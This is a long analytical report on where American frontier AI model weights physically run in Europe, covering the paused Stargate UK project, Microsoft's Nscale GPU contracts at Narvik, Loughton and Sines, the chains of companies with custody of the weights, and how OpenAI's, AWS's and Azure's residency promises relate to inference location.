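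Another explanation is that OpenAI wanted to limit new spending. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) linked the pause to the company's efforts to scale back its plans before a stock market listing. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, made the same connection in the Computer Weekly article, and also cited uncertain supplies of advanced chips and doubts about how soon AI would pay for itself. He also suspected that OpenAI wanted to press ministers for clearer support. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to expand its London office.

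The North East Combined Authority called the pause disappointing and blamed national problems with energy prices and regulatory certainty, not any weakness in the region. Its defence of the region has some support, because the Blackstone-owned developer QTS was continuing with its project in Blyth, in the same Growth Zone. QTS told Place North East that it would begin the foundations of its first building there that spring. But QTS builds data centres for other companies to use, and such landlords commonly pass the electricity bill on to their tenants, so its decision to continue is only modest evidence that a company in OpenAI's position could bear British power prices.

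The evidence from both countries best fits the explanation that OpenAI was limiting its spending and that energy costs made Britain an easy place to cut. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published the calculations behind its decision.

### The site that OpenAI apparently never visited

On 3 July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key Stargate UK site before announcing the project. The Next Web summarised the investigation the next day and took it as a sign that press releases had replaced proper checks.

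The finding matters more for the officials who had told the public that OpenAI would take the GPUs than for OpenAI, because it suggests that the plan was at a very early stage when they did so. A company that is only exploring a purchase has little reason to inspect the building before announcing its interest, and it can send engineers before it signs.

After an earlier Guardian investigation, in March, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". The investigation had found that a government press release described a £1.9 billion contract with Nscale that nobody had signed.

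(The Next Web's summary also mentions a scaffolding yard where the Guardian had expected to find building work. The yard was at Loughton, the site meant for Microsoft, so it has no bearing on OpenAI's plans.)

### Did OpenAI's weights reach any Stargate UK machines?

OpenAI almost certainly never ran its models at Stargate UK. It would have needed GPUs, and neither OpenAI nor Nscale has announced that any were installed for the project. OpenAI was still describing its interest as exploratory after the date for the first delivery had passed. It could have tested a model on a few Nscale servers without telling anyone, but there is no evidence that it did.

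As of December 2026, OpenAI has announced neither a restart nor a replacement. According to The Next Web, a smaller British project by Nscale, Nvidia and the telecoms company BT was going ahead in July. It is to provide up to 14 MW at three existing BT sites, enough for roughly 4,200 to 6,400 GPUs at the rates used above. The companies present it as "sovereign" capacity, much as Stargate UK was, but OpenAI is not a partner.

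## What does Microsoft rent from Nscale in Norway and Britain?

Microsoft has contracted with Nscale for about 52,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs and more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs at Narvik. It also contracted for about 23,000 GB300s at Loughton but withdrew in October 2026, and neither company has announced a British replacement. Microsoft has not said which AI models it will run in Norway, but they could include OpenAI's, which it has a licence to use.

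### The Narvik contract

Microsoft signed a deal with Nscale and Aker on 17 September 2025, which Aker (2025) called a "binding five-year customer agreement" worth about $6.2 billion. The computing capacity was to arrive in stages from 2026, and Aker expected the income to help pay for the project.

The number of GPUs came out a month later. Nscale (2025) announced that it would supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GB300s in all, at Narvik, at Loughton, in Texas and at Sines in Portugal. Narvik's share was about 52,000. If the $6.2 billion pays for all of those for five years, the price works out as follows:

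$6.2 billion ÷ 52,000 GPUs ≈ $119,000 per GPU
$119,000 ÷ 5 years ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $2.72 per GPU per hour

SemiAnalysis puts the retail price of the same GPU at $5.00 an hour, so Microsoft would pay a little over half of that. A customer that rents tens of thousands of GPUs for five years can expect a large discount.

In April 2026 Microsoft added more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs to the deal, for delivery in 2027. Nscale gave no price. Bloomberg described the Rubin GPUs as an addition to the $6.2 billion commitment, which suggests that Microsoft still expects the GB300s.

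The buildings now under contract look too small for both orders. At 2.3 kW per GPU, the rate implied by the original plan for the site, the electricity needed would be:

82,000 GPUs × 2.3 kW ≈ 190 MW

That would fit within the 230 MW planned for the campus, but the three buildings that HENT has contracted to build total only 100 MW. Nscale will need to order more buildings unless the Rubin GPUs will replace some of the GB300s.

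The first deliveries have probably been delayed too. Aker promised them from 2026, but the site is not due to start production until 2027. Neither Microsoft nor Nscale has publicly explained the difference.

### Loughton, from scaffolding yard to lost tenant

In January 2025 Nscale announced that it had bought a site at Loughton, its first in Britain, as part of a plan to invest $2.5 billion in British data centres over three years. According to Computer Weekly, Nscale said the site was "equipped with" 50 MW of computing capacity, which it could raise to 90 MW.

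That capacity had not been built. Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre* also noted that the site was still a scaffolding yard, as the Guardian had found. The project had received outline planning approval in 2024, which approves building on a site in principle and usually leaves the detailed design for a later application.

The project gained a customer when Microsoft committed to it in September 2025. Nscale was to install the GB300s from the first quarter of 2027. It had earlier hoped to finish by the end of 2026, and Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears* attributes the later date to a wish for Nvidia's latest processors. The plan had also grown to 50 MW, 50% more than the original proposal. Loughton's council wanted proof that the data centre would not raise residents' electricity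 bills.

Problems with electricity supply stopped the project. By late September 2026 it was publicly known that the grid might not be able to supply the site until the 2030s. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) compared the full 90 MW, used continuously, with the consumption of about 315,000 typical British homes. A delay of several years is especially damaging for a building full of GPUs, because Nvidia is already moving from the GB300 to the Rubin generation and the chips Microsoft had ordered would be well out of date by the 2030s.

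The Telegraph reported Microsoft's withdrawal on 18 October. Microsoft told Network World that the decision "relates to a single site" (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Nscale blamed a grid problem affecting all of London and said it was exploring other sources of power for Loughton, along with other British sites.

Aker, Nscale's largest shareholder, played down the loss. Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026) reports that its chief executive was trying to reassure investors before Nscale's stock market listing. No official value for the Loughton contract is public, but an estimate is possible. SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) cites press reports that the four-site package was worth up to $24 billion, or about $120,000 per GPU, which is almost exactly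 the Narvik price:

23,000 GPUs × $120,000 ≈ $2.8 billion

That is less than 3% of Nscale's $103.4 billion of customer commitments, so "minor" is a fair description for investors. The effect on Britain is larger, because Loughton and the paused Stargate UK together accounted for 92% of the GPUs in Nscale's British headline figure.

### How much of Nscale's business is Microsoft?

The best figures come from the prospectus for Nscale's New York listing, part of the Form S-1 it filed on 18 September 2026 and amended on 12 November. The September figures cover contracts as of 31 August, so they probably still include Loughton.

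Microsoft's contracts with Nscale allow for payments of up to about $43.8 billion through December 2033, or 42% of Nscale's contract total, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). Anthropic, which has contracted for capacity on a campus in West Virginia, accounts for another 43%, up to $44.6 billion. Other customers make up the remaining 15%.

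Very little of this capacity is in service:

| On 31 August 2026 | Active | Active and contracted | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5% |
| GPUs | about 25,000 | 461,000 | 5.4% |

(Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, treats the 461,000 GPUs as coming on top of the 25,000. EconoTimes counts the 25,000 among them, which fits the label "active and contracted" better.)

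Deutscher counts five operating Nscale facilities, in Ireland, Norway and Portugal. The Norwegian capacity is presumably at Glomfjord, Nscale's older site, because Narvik is still under construction. Nscale is developing Glomfjord for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. EconoTimes reports that cooling leaks, local regulations and construction delays had put the project six months behind schedule by October.

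Nscale's contracts set delivery milestones and service requirements, and it pays penalties for delay. Anthropic may terminate part of its agreement if Nscale misses a stated deadline. Press coverage of the filing does not describe an equivalent right for Microsoft. Microsoft withdrew from Loughton, but the companies have not said whether it used a termination clause or negotiated its exit. It is therefore unclear how late Narvik would have to be before Microsoft could leave.

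Microsoft has shown one other sign of caution. According to Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, the Financial Times reported in November that Microsoft had turned down an option, worth tens of billions of dollars, to more than double its Texas contract. On the day Seglsten's article appeared, Nscale retracted as incorrect the statement in its October 2025 announcement that Microsoft held an option on a 700 MW second phase in Texas. The newspaper and the company seem to disagree about whether Microsoft had an option to turn down. Neither account affects what Microsoft has already agreed to take at Narvik.

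### What a hyperscaler buys from a neocloud

The price suggests that Microsoft is renting GPUs at Narvik, not just space for its own. It is paying about $119,000 per GPU. Each GPU's share of the buildings comes to roughly $16,000, based on the accordion on Nscale's construction loan, which works out at about $6.9 million per megawatt. Five years of electricity at an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $8,000. Most of the rest must be for the hardware, its financing and Nscale's profit.

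Reports describe the Loughton deal similarly. In a story published by Deccan Chronicle as *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026), AFP wrote that Microsoft had agreed to "lease computing capacity". Microsoft wanted working computers, and Nscale had to provide the building for them.

In a deal of this kind, the neocloud finds a site with electricity, builds or rents a building, and borrows money to buy the GPUs. It installs and tests them with their network, storage and cooling, then hands the machines over to the hyperscaler, which connects them to its own network and runs its own cloud software on them. The hyperscaler's customers buy an ordinary Azure service and don't need to deal with the neocloud.

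In the United States, for example, Nscale (2026) announced loans of about $3 billion for sites in Texas and North Carolina, mainly to pay for GPUs and the networking and storage that go with them. Nscale leases the Texas campus for the hardware promised to Microsoft from another company, Ionic Digital, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal, Secures Texas Site* (2025).

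By renting, Microsoft gains capacity without having to find the site, spreads the cost over years, and passes much of the construction risk to Nscale. When the grid connection at Loughton fell years behind, Microsoft could leave, while Nscale kept a plot of land without enough power. The disadvantage for Microsoft is that another company's employees work in the building and may handle the machines.

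It is less certain how much of the software at Narvik Microsoft will control. In 2025, Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, described the company's approach as combining data centres, GPUs and "orchestration", software that assigns work to machines. Hyperscalers usually prefer their own orchestration software, but the Narvik contract is private, so it would be unsafe to assume that Nscale's administrators have no access.

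### What changes when Microsoft is the tenant?

The table uses the five layers described earlier to compare two arrangements under which one of OpenAI's models could run at Narvik. The middle column is hypothetical, since OpenAI signed no contract. The right-hand column assumes that Microsoft runs its own cloud software, as hyperscalers normally do.

| Layer | If OpenAI rented whole servers from Nscale | If Microsoft rents them and runs OpenAI's model |
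|---|---|---|
| Land, building and power | Nscale | Nscale |
| Facility operation | Nordscale Operations | Nordscale Operations |
| Servers and network | Nscale | Nscale, with Microsoft connecting them to its network |
| Cloud software | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Model | OpenAI owns the weights and runs them | OpenAI owns the weights; Microsoft runs them under licence |

When Microsoft is the tenant, there is another company between OpenAI and the data centre. If OpenAI rented directly from Nscale, it would load the weights itself and could keep the encryption keys, write its security demands into the contract, inspect the site if the contract allowed it, and delete its copies whenever it liked. With Microsoft as tenant, Microsoft's engineers would load and delete the weights. OpenAI would have no contract with Nscale to enforce, so if it disliked how the Norwegian site handled failed drives,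 it would have to complain to Microsoft.

This does not necessarily make the weights less safe. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres, so its presence at Narvik would not give a new company access to them. Nscale and Nordscale would be new, but they would be there in either arrangement. Microsoft also has decades of experience running data centres, and it accounts for two-fifths of Nscale's contract value, which gives Nscale strong reasons to accept Microsoft's security terms.

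OpenAI, like any other developer whose weights Microsoft ran at Narvik, would still depend on Microsoft to negotiate proper safeguards and to notice if something went wrong. For a model Microsoft developed itself, it would be both developer and tenant, so it would not depend on a separate tenant to do this.

### Which models could Microsoft run at Narvik?

OpenAI's models are the most obvious candidates. Microsoft uses them in Copilot, its AI assistant, and sells access to them through Azure. Under an agreement the two companies announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to some of OpenAI's confidential research methods end by 2030 at the latest. The agreement expressly excludes model weights and the code for running them from that earlier deadline, so Microsoft has rights to both until 2032.

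Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in late April 2026, about two weeks after Microsoft enlarged its Narvik contract. Microsoft kept its right to run OpenAI's models, and its licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud company, which gives it more freedom to serve European customers without Microsoft.

The full licence is not public. It may restrict the countries where Microsoft can keep the weights, or require particular safeguards in buildings Microsoft does not own. Without the text, one can say only that Microsoft has a general right to run the models and has rented machines that can run them.

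Microsoft also develops its own models, called MAI, and could put them at Narvik without anyone's permission. Azure's catalogue offers models from other developers, including Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. Some are "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download, so a stolen copy would be worth little. For closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, custody matters as much as it does for OpenAI's. A listing in the catalogue does not show where a model runs, however, because its developer can sell it through Azure while running it elsewhere.

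Some of the GPUs may run none of these. Azure customers can rent GPUs and load models they have trained themselves, in which case the weights at Narvik would belong to the customer, such as a bank or a university. Microsoft could also use the site for training.

No public source names a model intended for Narvik. When the first contract was signed, Jon Tinter, a Microsoft business development executive, spoke of delivering the company's "latest and most advanced AI services" to cloud customers in Norway and across Europe. In April 2026 he mentioned only "the next generation of AI workloads". Nscale said only that the GPUs at Loughton would "power Microsoft Azure services".

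Tinter's remarks fit inference for European customers better than a large training project, and OpenAI's models are central to what Microsoft sells those customers. Microsoft will therefore probably run some of those models at Narvik once the site opens, and it could do so without any announcement from OpenAI.

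## Where else in Europe do American frontier models run?

In Europe, American frontier models run mainly in the ordinary cloud regions of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A region is a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company sells under a single name, such as Microsoft's Sweden Central. In 2026 customers were using recent OpenAI and Anthropic models through these regions while the Narvik site was still under construction. Two other arrangements work differently: Microsoft rents GPUs from Nscale at Sines in Portugal, and the German software company SAP has planned a public-sector service with OpenAI.

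### What a promised location implies

Cloud customers choose how far the provider may send each request. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs AI models for its customers through Bedrock, which has three settings for this, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*. Microsoft offers much the same three on Azure under other names.

| Where the request may run | AWS's name | Azure's name | What follows about the weights |
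|---|---|---|---|
| One region | In-Region | Standard/Regional | There is a copy in that region |
| A group of countries | Geographic | Data Zone | There is at least one copy somewhere in the group |
| Anywhere | Global | Global | Nothing about any particular country |

The published tables show the minimum number of places where the weights are, and they don't identify the buildings. A company that promises to run a model in Sweden must have a copy there, but a company that makes no such promise may still keep a copy there and use it whenever it has spare machines.

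The tables also go out of date quickly. In June 2026 Belacca (2026), an engineer who designs systems on Azure, found no practical way to filter Azure's catalogue for the models available in its European Union zone, and wrote a program to query Azure directly.

### OpenAI's models on Azure

Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure. In June 2026 its tables listed GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, in the EU Data Zone. Microsoft promises to process Data Zone requests in an EU member state but does not say which one. Customers could order the service from nine Azure regions, including Norway East. Because Norway is outside the EU, the model would have run in another country for Norwegian customers who chose this option.

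Microsoft made fewer promises about single countries. Among its pay-as-you-go options, the newest GPT model tied to one European region was GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and only in Sweden. In Britain and Norway the choice was older still. Both had a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Britain also had GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model from April 2025. (Microsoft lists reserved capacity separately, so large customers may have had more choice.)

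OpenAI's weights were therefore in Britain and Norway by June 2026, independently of Stargate. But British customers lacked a current OpenAI model with a promise that it would run in Britain, at least on pay-as-you-go terms, a gap that Stargate UK might have filled.

Azure's European offer seems to have kept up with OpenAI's releases since then. In July Microsoft announced the GPT-5.6 models for worldwide and Data Zone use. EUrouter's *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)*, a reseller's catalogue, lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as running through Sweden Central under the EU Data Zone terms. A reseller is a weaker source than Microsoft, but the listing is probably right because it gives both the region and the type of service. Under those terms, requests enter through Sweden Central, but Microsoft may process them in any EU member state.

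OpenAI also sells access directly, and OpenAI handles requests in Europe for some of those customers.

### Anthropic's models on three clouds

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not let its direct customers choose Europe as the place where a model runs. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two settings, "us" and "global". A customer who wants Claude to run in Europe has to buy it through a cloud company.

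AWS has the best-documented European service. On 1 November 2026 it listed Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with European routing from eight regions: Frankfurt, Zurich, Stockholm, Milan, Spain, Ireland, London and Paris. It also offered to run Opus 5.5 in London alone, which is strong evidence that AWS holds the weights of a recent frontier model in Britain.

AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* warns customers not to infer where their requests may go from the "eu" at the start of a service's name. According to AWS's *Claude Opus 5*, the "eu" service for that model can run a request from Paris in any of six EU regions. A request from London can run in those six or in London, and one from Zurich can run in those six or in Zurich. The service therefore includes two countries outside the EU, and a British customer who uses it may have the model run in Milan.

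AWS has custody of these copies. *Amazon Bedrock*, a page on AWS's question-and-answer forum, quotes the company's documentation on the process. The developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into an account that AWS owns and operates. AWS has one such account for each developer in each region, and developers cannot access them. AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, for customers who prefer to deal with the developer (AWS, 2026).

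Europe's access to the Claude Fable models, a more capable line than Opus, has been less steady. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, AWS offered it from northern Virginia and Stockholm, so the weights were in Sweden from the first day. The service stopped on 12 June after the US government applied export controls. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the cloud consultancy Classmethod, reports that the service had resumed by 1 July, with Ireland replacing Stockholm as the European region supplying the model.

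But customers had no promise that Fable 5 would run in Ireland. That July, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* listed only worldwide routing for European customers. AWS may have run the model in Ireland as part of a worldwide pool, in which case an Irish customer's request could have gone to Ireland, Virginia or Tokyo. Fable 5.1, released in September, has the same restriction. American customers can keep their requests in the United States, but AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists no equivalent option for Europeans. There may be copies of Fable 5.1 in Europe, but AWS's public documents do not establish that.

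Google Cloud also has a trial version of an EU-wide option for Claude, announced by Google engineer Tao Li, that shares requests among several regions while keeping the processing inside the EU. Anthropic lists two versions of Claude on Google Cloud, one managed by Google and the other by Anthropic, so either company may be running a model hosted there.

Azure is the exception. Claude became generally available on Microsoft Foundry, Azure's service for AI models, in the summer of 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that the European version had an address in Sweden but used worldwide routing, so the model might run in the United States. Anthropic remained responsible for running the model, even on Azure's machines. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who works with Dutch financial firms and said that a client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through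 Foundry for this reason.

Anthropic has not been entirely clear about when Claude will run in Europe on Foundry. The table in its *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Europe as available on AWS and Google Cloud and "coming soon" on Foundry, but further down, the same page includes Foundry among the ways to choose a European country. The table is more credible because it agrees with InfoQ's account.

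### When the developer owns the cloud

Amazon and Google both develop frontier models and run clouds. If Google runs its Gemini models in one of its own European data centres, no other company needs to hold the weights. AWS lists two of Amazon's own models, Nova Pro and Nova Lite, as running in its German sovereign region, which is part of a separate cloud for European customers and AWS's most strictly European service. The three Claude 5.5 models from Anthropic, AWS's best-known partner, are not available there.

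Custody matters much less for Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight. Where a cloud company runs them matters mostly for customers' data. In *Issue with Llama and Mistral Model Availability in Azure Sweden* (2025), a user named Leon asked Microsoft why Azure's Swedish region offered Llama only with worldwide routing. This was one user's experience, and Microsoft may have changed the options since.

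### Sines

Sines, a port on Portugal's Atlantic coast, is the closest European parallel to Narvik. Microsoft rents GPUs there from Nscale, but the data centre campus is owned and operated by Start Campus, whose shareholders include the American investment firm Davidson Kempner. The campus has permits for 1.2 GW, about five times the capacity planned for Narvik.

The first contract was for about 12,600 GB300 GPUs, with delivery from early 2026. *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft* (Laxmidas, 2026) reports that Nscale was still installing them in May. At least some were probably running by the end of August, because Nscale had an operating facility in Portugal by then. If so, Microsoft was using rented GPUs at Sines well before it could use any at Narvik.

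In May 2026 Microsoft ordered a much larger second batch. Nscale (2026) is to install more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs at Sines from late 2027, twice the number due at Narvik. It will spend €230 million on infrastructure that the campus shares and €465 million on a second building of 200 MW. That building looks about the right size for the order:

200,000 kW ÷ 66,000 GPUs ≈ 3.0 kW per GPU

This is within the range of 2.2 to 3.3 kW at Nscale's GB300 projects, although Rubin GPUs may need more power.

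It is less clear who will own the second building. Nscale describes its €465 million as an investment "in" the building, which could mean buying it, paying for its construction or fitting it out as a tenant. Start Campus sells everything from an empty building with a power supply to a finished data centre, so any of these is possible.

Nscale's lenders also have an interest in the machines. In February 2026 the company took out a $1.4 billion loan backed by GPUs to pay for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. The lender in such a loan can normally claim the equipment if the borrower defaults. Drives in the servers might still contain a copy of the weights, so it would matter whether the lender's claim covered whole servers and whether Microsoft could wipe the drives first.

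Microsoft has not named the models it will run at Sines. Laxmidas reports that Microsoft will use both batches to serve customers, so OpenAI's models are obvious candidates, as they are at Narvik.

Microsoft does not list a Portuguese region for Foundry, so customers cannot choose Sines. But Portugal is in the EU, and the EU Data Zone covers every member state, so Microsoft could send a French customer's request to Nscale's machines at Sines and still keep its promise about location. Whether it does so is not public, and a customer would have no easy way to find out.

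Nscale advertised the first batch as a source of "sovereign AI solutions within the EU". The machines are in the EU, but their tenant is American and their supplier is British.

### OpenAI for Germany

OpenAI and SAP announced OpenAI for Germany on 24 September 2025, eight days after Stargate UK (OpenAI, 2025). They wanted to give employees of German governments, administrations and research institutions access to OpenAI's technology, for work such as managing records and analysing administrative data. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, would provide the service using Microsoft's Azure technology.

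At Narvik and Sines, Microsoft is the tenant and sells the service to its own customers. In Germany, Delos would instead be the cloud provider, running software supplied by Microsoft. A German public body would therefore deal with a German company, even though the cloud software and the models came from the United States.

SAP (2025) planned to expand Delos's existing infrastructure in Germany to 4,000 GPUs for AI work. If each GPU had as much memory as a GB300, they could hold up to 500 copies of the illustrative two-trillion-weight model, at eight GPUs per copy. But 4,000 is half the number of GPUs in the first stage of Stargate UK and a third of the number in the first batch at Sines, and SAP hoped to serve "millions" of public employees. SAP said further growth would depend on demand, and that it might use its own infrastructure or work with colocation companies, which rent out data centre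 space.

The announcement did not name the models or the buildings, or specify whether OpenAI would deliver the weights to Delos directly or through Microsoft, which has its own licence to them. It seems to imply that Delos would run OpenAI's models on the 4,000 GPUs, because the partners described the service as built in Germany and subject to strict rules on data sovereignty, but it does not say so explicitly.

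The partners planned to launch OpenAI for Germany in 2026. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the service has opened, so it is safer to treat it as a plan than as a known location of OpenAI's weights.

### How many companies stand between the developer and the machines?

The European arrangements follow three patterns: a hyperscaler in its own data centre, a hyperscaler in a neocloud's data centre, and a European operator running American technology. The table gives one example of each. The Sines column shows Microsoft running an OpenAI model there, which is likely but unconfirmed, and the German column shows the 2025 plan.

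| | Hyperscaler's own building: Claude Opus 5.5 on AWS in London | Hyperscaler inside a neocloud: an OpenAI model at Sines | European operator: OpenAI for Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | AWS | Start Campus | SAP or a colocation company |
| Servers | AWS | Nscale | Delos Cloud, presumably |
| Cloud software | AWS | Microsoft, presumably | Delos Cloud, using Microsoft's software |
| Supplier of the weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
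| Outside companies involved | One | Three | Two or three |

The count for Germany treats SAP and Delos as one company and includes Microsoft, which supplies the software. The count for London could be too low because hyperscalers rent some of their buildings from specialist landlords. The count is zero when a company such as Amazon runs its own model in its own building.

Contracts are simplest in the first pattern. Anthropic can negotiate security terms with AWS, and AWS can enforce them on its own staff. At Sines, OpenAI's terms would have to pass through its agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's with Nscale, and Nscale's with Start Campus. If a Start Campus technician let a stranger into the server room, OpenAI would have no direct claim against Start Campus under these contracts. Narvik has a slightly shorter chain, because Nscale owns the site and has a majority stake in the company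 that will look after it.

The number of companies involved is only a rough guide to the danger to the weights, though. A landlord who can unlock the door but cannot log in to the servers is less of a threat than a single company whose administrators can do both. In the first pattern, the hyperscaler has all of these powers, so the developer must trust it almost completely. Splitting these powers among several companies gives more people some access to the site, but it can also leave fewer people able to copy a model on their own.

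In the German pattern, Microsoft's power would come mainly from its software. Even if its employees never entered a Delos building, an update they wrote could change what an administrator can read. Delos's independence from Microsoft would therefore depend on whether its own engineers can inspect, delay or refuse those updates, and on whether the service could keep running without the updates.

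## Do OpenAI's UK and European data residency offers place weights there?

OpenAI's European data residency offer places weights in Europe, because customers who buy directly from OpenAI can have its models run there, which requires a local copy of the weights. Its UK offer does not place weights in Britain, since OpenAI promises only to store the customer's data there. Microsoft does sell access to OpenAI models with a promise that they will run in Britain, and in June 2026 it offered GPT-5.4 on those terms.

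Data residency is a promise to keep a customer's prompts, files and replies in a named country or region, which does not require model weights to be there. Inference residency is a promise to run the model in the region, which requires a copy of the weights there. OpenAI has announced both as "data residency", so the name alone is not enough to tell where the weights are.

### How the offer grew

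On 5 February 2025, OpenAI introduced European data residency for ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the API, which lets customers' own software send requests to OpenAI's models. At launch, API customers could choose to have their data processed in Europe, but ChatGPT customers could only have it stored there. If OpenAI processed API data in Europe as promised, it had weights there by early 2025, months before it announced any Stargate project in Norway or Britain.

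OpenAI's UK data residency offer began on 24 October 2025, with the Ministry of Justice as its first user. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) described it as an option for customers "to store their data in the UK" and as "separate from Stargate UK". OpenAI has since paused Stargate UK, which was to run its models on British computers, but the storage offer continues.

By 27 October OpenAI had extended the choice of storage to ten regions. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025) announced the wider choice a month later and said that OpenAI would handle API requests "in-region", which a British customer could easily have taken as a promise to run the model in Britain. OpenAI's current API documentation rules that out. Either the terms changed or the announcement was loosely worded. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose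 where to host their data* pointed out at the time that the choice covered only data at rest (data saved on a drive), not data in use for inference.

OpenAI began offering inference residency for ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, letting eligible Enterprise, Edu and healthcare customers have the model run on GPUs in the United States or Europe. By August OpenAI had added the United Arab Emirates, where it offered only GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna there by the end of October, and the whole GPT-5.6 family by late November. Throughout this period, OpenAI offered only data storage in Britain. It says it plans to add more places for inference but has not named Britain.

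### What API customers get

In November 2026 OpenAI offered API customers data storage in ten regions and processing in three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. "Europe" here means Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). OpenAI could therefore process a "European" request in Norway but not in Britain.

For a project set to the UK, OpenAI stores content in Britain if the feature in use needs to save any. It may process the content elsewhere and keep it there temporarily. One reason is prompt caching, in which the GPU machines save part of their work on a prompt to avoid repeating it if the same text arrives again. If those machines are abroad, the encrypted cache can stay there for up to 24 hours.

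OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as supporting EU residency in its standard service, so the weights of all four should be in Europe. GPT-6 Astra's position is less clear, because OpenAI includes it among the models eligible for data residency but omits it from the sentence that names the other four. The GPT-6.2 models were not on the list on 23 November, although a reseller was offering them through Microsoft's EU Data Zone.

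A project with UK data residency cannot use the GPT-6.1 models, because OpenAI supports them only with American and European residency. Storing a customer's data does not require model weights, so the restriction must have another cause. The restriction also shows that a list of the models available in a region is a poor guide to where they run. OpenAI gives a similar warning about one of its API services: "Availability in a region does not imply that inference is performed in that region."

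The residency promise has several exceptions:

- By default, OpenAI logs prompts and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers who choose a region outside the United States must first get approval for controls that keep most of their content out of these logs. OpenAI can withdraw the controls from a customer to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content.
- OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material, whatever controls the customer has.
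- Account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests count as "system data", which OpenAI may store and process anywhere.
- Outside tools that a customer connects to the model follow their own providers' rules.

These exceptions concern customers' data, not the weights. OpenAI does not promise in its API documentation that only staff in the chosen region can access that data.

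OpenAI also charges 10% more for data residency on eligible models released since 5 March 2026. It makes no exception for regions that offer only storage, so British customers apparently pay the surcharge without getting inference in the UK.

### What ChatGPT customers get

For Enterprise and Edu customers who choose Britain, OpenAI stores conversations, uploaded files, custom versions of ChatGPT and their backups there, but makes no promise about where the model runs. Customers who choose Europe can also have the model run there.

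A London company that stores its records in Britain cannot also choose European inference, because OpenAI requires the same region for both. The company therefore does not know even roughly where the GPUs are.

European inference residency covers work on GPUs, but OpenAI may use ordinary processors outside Europe for much of the other computing, such as extracting the text from a PDF, checking a login or routing a request. Web searches and connected apps may also send information abroad. Features still in testing have no residency. Changing the residency setting affects only new conversations. Customers who buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's AWS Marketplace can store their data in any of the ten regions but can get inference residency only in the United States.

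OpenAI offers only named models in the Emirates but sets no such limit for Europe. The models that serve European workspaces should therefore be in Europe, though OpenAI does not list them.

ChatGPT Business, a separate plan, offers much less. In August 2026 OpenAI was gradually introducing a choice of storage region for it, without inference residency. According to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, the company also keeps a copy of every prompt and reply in the United States for a limited time to monitor safety and abuse, even if the customer chooses another region.

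### Buying OpenAI's models from Microsoft

Microsoft separates storage from inference more explicitly. Customers choose an Azure region for the service, and Microsoft stores their data in the "geography" that contains it. They also choose one of three deployment types (global, Data Zone or regional), which determines where the model may run. For a global deployment in UK South, the region around London, Microsoft stores the data in the UK but does not promise to run inference there, much as with OpenAI's UK offer.

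Customers can buy each type as pay-as-you-go or "provisioned", which reserves a fixed amount of capacity. The difference matters a great deal in Britain. The table gives the newest general-purpose GPT model that Microsoft listed under each promise in June 2026, and its version date.

| Where Microsoft promised to run it | Pay-as-you-go | Reserved capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
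| Norway | GPT-4o (November 2024) | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
| EU Data Zone | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |

Britain was the only European country where customers could reserve GPT-5.4 in a single region. Microsoft therefore had an OpenAI model in Britain that was only one main release behind the newest, even though Stargate UK had delivered nothing. Norway had only GPT-4o-generation models on comparable terms.

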